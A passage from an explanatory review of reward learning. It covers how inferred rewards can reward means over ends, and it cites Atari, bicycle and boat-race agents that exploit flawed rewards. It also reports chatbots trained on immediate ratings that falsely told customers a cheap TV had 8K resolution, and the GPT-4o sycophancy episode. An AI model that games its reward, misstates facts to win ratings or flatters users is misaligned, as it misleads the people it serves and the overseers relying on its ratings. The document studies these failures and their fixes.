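where $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At $\beta = 0$ the inferred reward would be the true one, and at $\beta = 1$ it is pure value. The table shows how much conflation it takes before staying at the means becomes optimal.

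| $M$ | $\epsilon$ | Best true average | Staying wins if the means has a reward above | Staying wins if $\beta$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/15 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 12.6% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.2% |

The paper's first theorem generalises the pattern in the last column. For any fixed degree of conflation $\beta > 0$, the best policy for the inferred reward averages −1 once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. But for a given $M$ and $\epsilon$, a small enough $\beta$ does no damage.

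The second theorem shows how a standard reward learner could infer the value function instead of the reward. Suppose raters compare pairs of single-step clips that start in the same state, and judge each clip by its bootstrapped return, which includes the value of the final state. The reward of the starting state cancels, so the choice depends only on the values of the final states. The learner assumes that raters add up rewards, and its reward function depends only on the state. To fit the choices, it must give the final states rewards that differ by the same amounts as their values. With unlimited data, and enough different pairs to link all the states, the inferred reward equals the value function plus a constant.

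The third theorem puts the two together. If raters know the correct values in the three-state example and the learner works in this way, the best policy for the inferred reward averages −1 for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, provided that

$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}.$$

For $\epsilon = 1/15$, $M$ only has to exceed 1.08, so the end need not be especially valuable. With $M = 20$, staying at the means earns 16.8 per step under the inferred reward, while going round earns 2.1. The raters have made no mistakes and hold no false beliefs. They prefer the means to the common state because it is the only way to the end, but the learner treats the means as rewarding in itself, so its best policy stays there and never reaches the end.

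Real clips last longer than one step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* predicts that longer clips will produce a mixture of reward and value, with the same result, but does not prove this. Value should make up a smaller share of the mixture as clips get longer, because the value of the final state is counted only once while the rewards along the way add up.

### Why the advantage is safer than the value

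Knox and colleagues proved that the exact optimal advantage, unlike the value, is safe to use as a reward. Both contain the same information about the future, but an advantage compares an action with the best one available in the same state. In the three-state example with $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, moving on always has an advantage of 0. Staying in the common state has an advantage of −1.12, the average reward the agent gives up by wasting a step. Staying at the means has an advantage of −2.12, because the agent also loses another 1 of reward. Going round is therefore the best policy under this reward.

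With value as the reward, an agent earns 16.8 on every step it spends at the means. If it earned the *change* in value instead, it would receive 16.8 once, on arrival, and nothing for staying. Its gains and losses would cancel by the time it returned to the common state, so it could not earn anything from these changes alone by going around a loop.

A reward function that depends only on the state cannot represent the advantage. If it scores the agent's current state, staying at the means and moving on get the same score. If it scores the next state, arriving at the means from the common state, which is good, gets the same score as staying there, which is bad. A learner with such a function has to account for the raters' foresight in another way, so it learns the value of each state.

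A reward function that also takes the action as input can represent the advantage, but the learner may not find it. When both clips in every pair start in the same state, the choices show how the actions in that state compare but leave a constant for each state undetermined, so the learner could fit the Q-value just as well as the advantage. Moving on from the means would then score 16.8 and staying would score 14.6, which is the correct ranking. But an agent that adds up these scores gets a far higher total by staying, because it can collect 14.6 on every step. Taking the highest-scoring action in each state would again avoid the problem.

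### Ladders, bicycles and boats

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without access to the score. An agent first imitated an expert's recorded games, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips per game. The reward model received only the screen images as input, and adding the agent's actions brought no significant improvement. In most runs, a program supplied the comparisons by checking which clip had the higher true score.

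Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though starting with a good reward model should have made training easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed.

A video shows the Montezuma's Revenge agent stuck at the top of a ladder that it has to climb to get a key and complete the level. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* notes that the predicted reward is high when the agent moves up the ladder, which suggests that the reward model learned to reward a means. The agent can stay on the top rung indefinitely, but it can complete the level only once. The Private Eye agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped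 and missed. The paper treats this as a different kind of error, because the reward model seems to have rewarded almost catching the suspect.

The ladder example is good evidence that rewarding a means can trap an agent, but weaker evidence that the raters' foresight caused the problem. Runs with human labels failed at Montezuma's Revenge, so the frozen model most likely came from a run in which the program supplied the labels, and the program ignored what would happen after a clip. The model could have learned to reward climbing the ladder in other ways. If a clip contains both the end of the climb and the key, its total does not show which frames earned the points. Some runs also used automatic labels that preferred any clip of the expert to any early clip of the agent, which could have favored climbing because experts climb the ladder.

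The runs with human raters fit the theory better. Ibarz and colleagues gave raters the usual instruction to judge only the clip itself, but the raters still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what the paper calls "reward pits", where agents got trapped in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. Human labels gave clearly worse results than the program's labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better results only in Beamrider. Some of the worse results had causes other than the raters' foresight. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters penalised dying, which the game's score does not, and the game is very sensitive to labelling errors.

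An inferred reward can also look accurate in tests and still fail in this way. Ibarz and colleagues compared the predicted and true rewards of trained agents over 25 steps and over 1,000 steps. In Q\*bert, the model trained on human labels missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but its predictions matched the true score well over 1,000 steps. Small errors tend to average out over a long run unless the agent is optimised to exploit them. An agent that maximises the predicted reward can find the behaviour that the model overrates most and repeat it for the rest of the episode.

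Two older cases are often cited alongside these, but they used hand-written rewards. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the reward was for getting closer to the goal rather than for reaching it, and the agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances. On an off-centre circle, the bicycle moves closer to the goal for half of each lap and further away for the other half. The agent gains reward over a full lap only if the penalty for riding away is smaller than the reward for riding closer. If the two cancelled out, as they do in potential-based shaping, the agent would gain nothing by circling.

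The other case is a boat race described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent played CoastRunners, a game in which most people try to finish the race quickly. Its reward was the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the route, not from progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) uses the race as an example of how rewards for intermediate steps can change the optimal policy when they are not potential-based.

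The boat's strategy earned more reward than finishing the course would have, so it was not stuck in a poor local optimum. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race; nobody had confused reward with value while learning from data. The bicycle and boat examples therefore show what happens when a means to the goal is itself rewarded, and the result is the same whether a person writes that reward or a network learns it. They do not show how often reward learners confuse the two.

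### How far the theory reaches

The first and third theorems apply only to the three-state example. The second covers any finite environment, but it describes what the learner infers and leaves open whether the resulting policy is bad. For other tasks, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* offers two conditions under which to expect trouble, without a proof:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
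- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

Changing the example shows that both conditions matter. If the agent could always leave the common state at once ($\epsilon = 1$), a round trip would take three steps, and staying at the means would be the best policy only if its inferred reward were above 10. If the agent could not stay at the means, it could collect the false reward only once per trip, and going round would remain the best policy for any $x$ above −20. By this reasoning, rewarding a means should do little harm when the agent can use it only once for each success, but is dangerous when the agent can stay at it, repeat it, or undo and redo it.

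The paper's more realistic examples are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for gradually longer periods. A reward learned from comparisons of transcripts would probably favour sessions in which the patient resists briefly, since this is a step towards recovery. But a cured patient leaves and the reward stops, so the best policy for that reward may be to repeat the short exercise indefinitely. The developer would presumably notice and correct this, but the AI could then repeat another intermediate step instead.

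The exact definition of conflation is also narrow, because it requires the learned reward to be a weighted sum of the true reward and the value function. The paper acknowledges that a real learned reward is unlikely to have exactly this form. It predicts that anticipation will still have a strong influence, but does not measure how strong.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves a broader but weaker result. It calls two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy improves the return under one and worsens it under the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies, any two rewards that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant. This covers every kind of error in an inferred reward, but it guarantees only that some change of policy improves the inferred return and worsens the true one. The agent may never make that change, and the best policy for the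 inferred reward may still be good for the real task. Over a restricted set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, two rewards can rank policies differently without being hackable.

### Can whole-trajectory comparisons repair the reward?

One reply is that a person who watched the agent sit at the means would object, and Ibarz and colleagues found support for this. They saw persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When it kept learning from new comparisons during training, raters could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common, though performance sometimes dropped for a while first.

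Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, turn this idea into a method called PBRR. It starts from a hand-written reward and learns a correction $g$ from comparisons:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and compares its trajectories with those of a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations. It then refits the correction to all comparisons so far. If the written reward ranks a pair correctly, an extra penalty keeps the correction close to zero on both trajectories. If the written reward ranks the pair wrongly, the penalty applies only to the better trajectory, so the method tends to lower the reward of the worse one. This suits written rewards that are too high in some places, as in the boat race. The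 penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate, so the method can still fix other errors.

The comparisons cover whole trajectories, which should help because little or nothing is left to anticipate at the end of one, so the raters' expectations are less likely to affect the reward. A trajectory is also long enough to show a loop. In the three-state example, 170 steps of going round earn about 190, while staying at the means for that long loses 170, so the choice is easy. Because the correction depends on the whole transition, it can lower the reward for staying at the means without lowering the reward for arriving there.

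Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks in which the written reward leads to bad behaviour. The tasks involve pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, self-driving cars merging onto a motorway, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. In the motorway task, the written reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and the best way to raise it is to block the slip road. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors. Each round used between 361 and 6,241 comparisons, depending on the task.

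In all four tasks, PBRR matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch, and its policies always ended up better than the reference policy. With nine runs of each method, it was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round of every task except the motorway. PBRR worked about as well with a random reference policy. But the written reward had to contain some information about the task. When the experimenters replaced it with a random network in the tomato world, PBRR did not get close to the best policy.

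Some of the improvement comes from the extra penalties. Without them, the corrected reward became too high for the reference policy's actions. In the tomato world, the agent then copied the reference policy, which watered only three of the tomatoes, and did not explore the rest of the grid.

The method that learned from scratch failed in the tomato world. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. In the 1,800 comparisons used for training, trajectories with more tomatoes always won, and the method learned to reward being at a tomato. The best policy for that reward was to stay at one tomato for ever. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues identify this as a case of treating a means as an end. The comparisons covered complete trajectories and came from a program that knew the true return, so human expectations did not affect them. Visiting tomatoes was correlated with success in the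 data, but the agent's policy broke that correlation. Comparing whole trajectories therefore removes one source of the problem but does not prevent it, and much depends on whether the comparisons include the policy that exploits the current reward.

Once PBRR's policy stops changing, it is guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference policy, though not necessarily optimal, provided the comparisons are free of errors, cover every relevant pair and follow regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in which the first correction leads the agent to an option that is better than the reference policy's choice but not optimal. The next comparison agrees with the written reward, so the method makes no further corrections and never tries the best option. A version with more exploration has stronger guarantees if the return is a linear function of known features, but it was impractical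 for these tasks.

A repaired reward can also fail when a policy is trained on it for longer. Training a new policy for longer than during the repair improved performance in the pandemic task, but in the insulin task performance eventually deteriorated. The comparisons had corrected the exploits that the agent found within the original training time, and longer training apparently uncovered others.

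Whole trajectories also make it harder for the learner to tell which steps to correct. Each trajectory has 300 steps in the motorway task and 5,760 in the insulin task, where Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to cut trajectories into three parts to fit them into memory. They suspect that this difficulty explains much of the noise in their results, and note that shorter segments would make it easier to assign credit. But for short segments they would have needed a realistic model of how people judge an unfinished task, and regret took too much computation in these environments.

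Labelling errors also make the task harder, although a slight increase in the error rate had no effect on PBRR in the tomato world. Performance fell when the experimenters halved how strongly differences in return influenced the labels. For example, a pair that the program had labelled correctly 90% of the time was then labelled correctly only 75% of the time. No people took part in these experiments, and it is unclear how accurately a person could compare two insulin schedules that each involve nearly two thousand decisions.

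## What happens when people give feedback before they see the consequences?

When someone asks a chatbot which laptop to buy and rates the answer before the laptop arrives, the rating includes a forecast of how the purchase will turn out. The bootstrapped return similarly includes a guess at what happens after the clip. Someone who compares two complete trajectories has little left to predict, because both runs are over.

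A robot in a clip has little influence over what the rater expects, but a chatbot that gives advice supplies much of the information the user relies on to predict how that advice will turn out. The chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making bad advice sound better. Marklund and Van Roy's way of separating people's expectations from their goals does not cover this case, because it requires people to imagine the same environment after every clip, and each conversation can change what the user believes about the world.

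Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, write the two kinds of judgment as

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

where $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation and $U(s,z)$ is the return they can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act on what they now think. For the foresight value, $s$ comes from the user's own belief $b$, which the conversation has shaped. For the hindsight value, it comes from a separate model of the world with its own information $w$. The advice still affects the hindsight value, because it affects what the user does, but it cannot make a bad product look good.

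### Chatbots that give shopping advice

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each shopping task, a customer chooses between three products and needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot sees a table listing each product's price and eight features, some of which are marked as unspecified. The customer cannot see the features and has to ask the chatbot about them. The restaurant and course tasks work the same way.

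A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to two stores' chatbots, decided what to buy and chose the store whose service it preferred. With *immediate feedback*, it made this choice right after the conversations. With *partial hindsight*, it first learned something about the outcome, such as whether the product had the required feature. Training for each task used 10,000 of these comparisons.

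The true utility of a decision is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. If the product has the feature, the utility is the price of the cheapest option that has it divided by the price paid. In one example, the customer needed an 8K television. Options A and C both had 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. Buying C has a utility of 1, and buying A has a utility of 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback presented B as the cheapest 8K television, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

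The table gives averages for shopping chatbots based on Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO trains a reward model on the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to maximise that model's score. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
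| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

No decision scores below −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the customers bought something unsuitable. They would have done better to leave without buying anything, but they gave almost perfect ratings. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while utility fell, and the same happened in the restaurant and course tasks.

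Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots, based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked about features or prices, read replies the chatbot had generated in advance, and bought a product or left. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the regret rate measured how often they returned it.

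| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared these chatbots by their ratings at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Those ratings were not significantly correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but they were for the other chatbot.

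### Why a rough simulation can be enough

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad ones is unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. A simulation will sometimes be wrong, but as long as the simulator does not read the conversation, its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

Suppose a customer gives +1 for a suitable product and −1 for an unsuitable one, and the simulator is wrong about the product 20% of the time. Honest advice that leads to a suitable product then gets an average reward of 0.6, while a false claim that leads to an unsuitable one gets −0.6. The errors shrink the gap from 2 to 1.2, but honest advice still gets the higher reward. With immediate feedback, a customer who believes the false claim gives +1 for either the advice or the claim, and perhaps more for the claim if it makes the product seem cheaper.

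Liang and colleagues checked this by replacing the large simulator with Llama-2-7B, the small model the chatbot was based on. With PPO, average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

This protection covers only errors that the chatbot cannot exploit. If a simulator consistently overrates one brand, a chatbot can learn to recommend that brand without saying anything false about it. The chatbot can find this error through training even though the conversation did not cause it, just as agents found the states that a learned reward overrated.

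The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that, if hindsight covers $N$ steps, the difference in utility between two policies is accurate to within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

If each step is one day, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible return is 100. After 30 days of hindsight, the error could still be as large as 73. After a year, it is at most 2.5. People can easily judge a television after a month, but they need longer to judge career advice.

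In the shopping task, the "outcome" is a fact that was already true during the conversation. An evaluator who could see the product table would have caught the false claim about 8K resolution without any simulation. The experiments therefore do not separate the benefit of seeing the future from the benefit of checking a hidden fact. For advice about a job or a relationship, no such table exists, so the simulator would have to predict what happens. Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of cause and effect will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

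The human study has limits too. Participants shopped for an assigned requirement rather than something they wanted, and those who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. All the training feedback came from a language model. In a separate check, the model's preferences matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is reassuring, but a majority vote doesn't show how much individuals differ.

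### Ratings of deployed chatbots

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

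OpenAI observed the positive test results and the testers' doubts, but it inferred the role of the thumbs signal. It believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI does not report training a version without the thumbs signal. In the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

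The episode is good evidence that early ratings can miss a serious problem. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism that Liang and colleagues describe, since a user may press thumbs-up because they enjoy being flattered, without mispredicting what will follow.

Data from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, come closer to testing the role of hindsight. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. They looked for conversations that might lead someone to believe something false or to let the AI make a moral judgment or personal decision for them. These conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

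The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its moral judgments in ways that did not fit their own values. Users often expressed regret in these conversations. But ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they had not discovered the mistake.

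This fits the idea that ratings fall only once people see the consequences, though part of the result is close to circular, because someone who writes that they regret following the advice is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The data also do not show how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues separately tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit this kind of behaviour, selecting the answers the model scored highest did not change the rate of the behaviour much.

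A later rating may not help if users never connect the outcome with its cause. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week randomised study of 1,364 people, who either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or were given no chatbot. Participants consistently rated conversations with the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than those with the neutral one, and they felt increasingly understood by it. But they reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, and they did not spend less time with other people. Still, their ratings of the chatbot would not have revealed the difference, even after three weeks.

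Whether people come back is not a safe substitute for ratings either. Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people's stated likelihood of using a model again was 13% higher after a sycophantic conversation.

### When early and late measurements disagree

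Video and social media platforms have much more experience comparing early effects with late ones. They often rank content by predicted *engagement* (such as clicks, likes and watch time), and they sometimes run experiments for months or years. The first two cases below come from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which collected evidence from a workshop with industry experts. The third comes from another workshop report, *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026).

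| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | watch time up after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a test group | impressions up about 0.4% after a month | activity down after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | time spent down at first | time spent up after a year |

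In all three cases, a system that learned from the early measurement would have moved in the wrong direction. But these cases are probably not typical. The experts at the second workshop, who came from 15 platforms and four universities, mostly agreed that such reversals are rare and that the published literature overstates them because they make interesting stories. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But two months is too short to reveal a reversal that takes a year, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

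Using an early measurement to evaluate a change is also different from training a system to maximise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds a correlation between engagement after 7 days and after 60 days. If the platform then sends everyone a notification every seven days, 7-day engagement rises, but the old correlation no longer predicts 60-day engagement. A reward learned from past behaviour has the same weakness.

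All these measurements concern how much people use a platform, which may differ from how satisfied they are or whether the platform is good for them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) asked users directly about their satisfaction and trained a short-video recommender on their answers. In a seven-day experiment on 5.1% of the platform's main traffic, both satisfaction and watch time improved. The experiment cannot show whether the improvement lasted beyond those seven days.

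Other platforms try to reward the later behaviour itself. Pinterest trained a recommender to favour images that users would return to, and tested it for two months with about 12 million users in each group. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. This shows that a platform can train on delayed behaviour at large scale, though the main gain was in the behaviour the system had learned to predict.

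If the outcome takes too long to arrive, a system can estimate it from early signs and correct the estimate as more data come in. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a podcast recommender that estimated listening over 60 days this way. In a live test with new shows, it shifted its recommendations towards the ones that later held listeners' attention.

Choosing the early signs is difficult because keen users tend to do more of everything, so they click more and return more even if clicking has no effect on whether they return. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), several shallow signals changed from positive to negative predictors of sustained engagement, or the reverse, once the analysis accounted for how much content users had seen. Saving an item remained a positive predictor, but predicting who will return does not establish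 which recommendation made them return.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Some consequences of a reply appear within the same conversation, and these are much easier to simulate. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply $m_j$ by the expected quality of the whole conversation that follows from it:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\, m_j,\, \text{future turns})\big]$$

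To estimate this, a language model simulates the user for up to $w$ more turns. The conversation's reward $R^*$ combines task success with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

One example is a request for code that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code straight away, based on the wrong assumption that the user wants to remove common words. The other is a question about what the user needs. A language model that scores only helpfulness rates the first reply higher. A test of the code gives both replies zero, because the first reply's code is wrong and the second has no code yet. When the simulated conversation continues for two or three turns, the question receives a much higher score, because the user's answer leads to correct code.

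This score is a Q-value, so it works well for ranking replies to the same message but not for summing over a conversation, because extra turns alone could raise the total.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the original model instructed to ask clarifying questions. In simulated conversations, the trained model solved 13% of programming tasks, up from 11%, and answered 16.5% of mathematics problems correctly, up from 12.5%. The most direct evidence that looking further ahead helped comes from document writing, where rewards that looked one to three turns ahead generally gave better results than rewards for the immediate reply. Looking two turns ahead balanced performance and computation well.

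The researchers also asked 201 people to write a document with one of the assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% faster. These results show the whole method is useful, but the study with people did not include a model trained on immediate rewards, so it does not isolate the effect of looking ahead.

On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model. But it also asked more unnecessary questions, and answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. The simulated users had a known goal and the training tasks had reference answers, so the method mainly addressed the delay in the reward rather than uncertainty about what people want. Rewarding later turns can also lead to reward hacking that takes several steps.

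Real conversations provide some delayed feedback without a simulator. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message to reassess the previous reply. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, receives a paragraph and complains. The method recalculates the probability of each word in that paragraph as if the model had seen the complaint before replying. Words that become less likely count as mistakes, and training makes the model less likely to produce them. This catches errors that users notice by their next message, but it cannot catch a bad laptop recommendation before the laptop arrives. Sharma and colleagues also point out that people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to say so.

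## How far ahead should an agent plan when its reward is inferred?

An agent with a short planning horizon misses delayed goals, as the coffee robot did at $\gamma = 0.9$. A longer horizon solves this problem if the reward is correct, but when the reward is inferred, it also gives the agent time to set up ways to exploit the reward's errors.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of −0.01 at each step and a reward of 1 for a delivery after a 50-step trip. The reward model has a flaw that lets the robot, after 60 steps of preparation, make it register a delivery at every later step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, neither plan is worth starting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the delivery is worth 0.21 and the exploit about 54. No value in between makes only the delivery worthwhile, because the exploit becomes worthwhile at a discount factor of about 0.93 and the delivery only at about 0.98. With other numbers there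 might be a safe range, but an engineer would have to know about the flaw to find that range.

### Learning from an expert with a shorter horizon

Planning further ahead with a poorly estimated reward can give worse results, even when the agent doesn't deliberately exploit the reward's errors. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) studies this for rewards inferred from an expert's actions. A reward explains the expert if every action the expert takes has an advantage of zero and no other action has a positive one. Calculating advantages requires a discount factor, so the horizon affects which rewards explain the expert, even before an agent plans with one.

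Most algorithms use the expert's own discount factor, $\gamma_0$. Xu and colleagues use a smaller one, $\gamma$, both to infer the reward and to compute the policy, and then judge the policy by the true reward and $\gamma_0$. If $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and $H_0 = 1/(1-\gamma_0)$ are the two horizons in steps, their bound on the value lost compared with the expert is

$$\frac{V_{\text{expert}} - V_{\text{learned}}}{R_{\max}} \;\le\; H_0 - H + 2H^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}}$$

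Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $N$ is the number of expert state-action pairs, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that can be optimal at this discount factor. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The difference $H_0 - H$ is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and shrinks as the agent looks further ahead. The other term is the loss from misjudging the reward, which more data reduces. It contains $H^2$ because a longer horizon both makes the reward harder to estimate and makes each error count over more steps.

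The number of possible optimal policies also grows with the horizon. When later rewards count, they can outweigh the immediate one, so the action with the highest immediate reward is no longer always the best. Xu and colleagues prove that raising the discount factor never removes a policy from the set of possible optimal policies. The set contains a single policy at $\gamma = 0$ and at least $(|A|-1)^{|S|-1}|S|$ policies as $\gamma$ approaches 1, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With 100 states and four actions, that is more than $10^{49}$. Given only a few demonstrations, a learner choosing among so many policies can easily find one that matches the expert where there is data and goes wrong elsewhere.

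This count assumes that the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance. Otherwise, any deterministic policy could be optimal even at $\gamma = 0$, because one could reward exactly the actions it takes. The bound shows why there is a trade-off, but it is too loose to be much use for choosing a horizon. At $\gamma_0 = 0.99$ no policy can lose more than $100\,R_{\max}$, yet for 100 states and 10,000 expert pairs the bound at 95% confidence never falls below $93\,R_{\max}$.

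Xu and colleagues ran experiments on four kinds of simulated grid, with ten random environments of each kind. Two kinds had rewards only at a few goals, four among 100 cells in one and six among 225 in the other. In the other two, the reward was a function of nearby objects, linear in one and nonlinear in the other. The expert's discount factor was always 0.99. The researchers used two standard algorithms to learn rewards from different amounts of data, then counted the states in which the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert.

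The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks, for both algorithms and for every amount of data. With limited data, the number of wrong actions generally fell as the horizon grew, then rose sharply. With plenty of data, one algorithm did well even with very short horizons, because it could copy the expert's action in almost every state.

In the experiments, the best discount factor was high with very little data, dropped sharply as data increased, and then gradually rose again. The high initial value does not follow from the bound, which favours the shortest horizons when data are scarcest. Xu and colleagues explain that when the expert has visited only a few states, a long horizon helps the learner work out what to do in nearby states, and this benefit outweighs the overfitting.

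They also tested a practical way to choose the horizon. They learned a reward from 80% of the expert data at each of 20 discount factors, then kept the discount factor whose policy best matched the expert's actions in the remaining 20%. The chosen policies were almost as good as those selected with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and better than those learned at a discount factor of 0.99. But this method requires expert actions. If the data are comparisons of clips, held-out comparisons can be used to measure how well the reward model predicts people's choices, but not to determine how far ahead an agent should plan with it.

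A shorter horizon also does not always compensate for a wrong reward. In the three-state example, even an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the means if the inferred reward there is high enough.

### When the demonstrator discounts differently

Xu and colleagues fit the reward and the horizon together. Using the same reward with another horizon can give a different policy, and demonstrations may not be enough to determine which policy is right. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines this problem for people. Behavioural research often describes people as discounting *hyperbolically*, which means they give a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, for some constant $k$, instead of $\gamma^t$.

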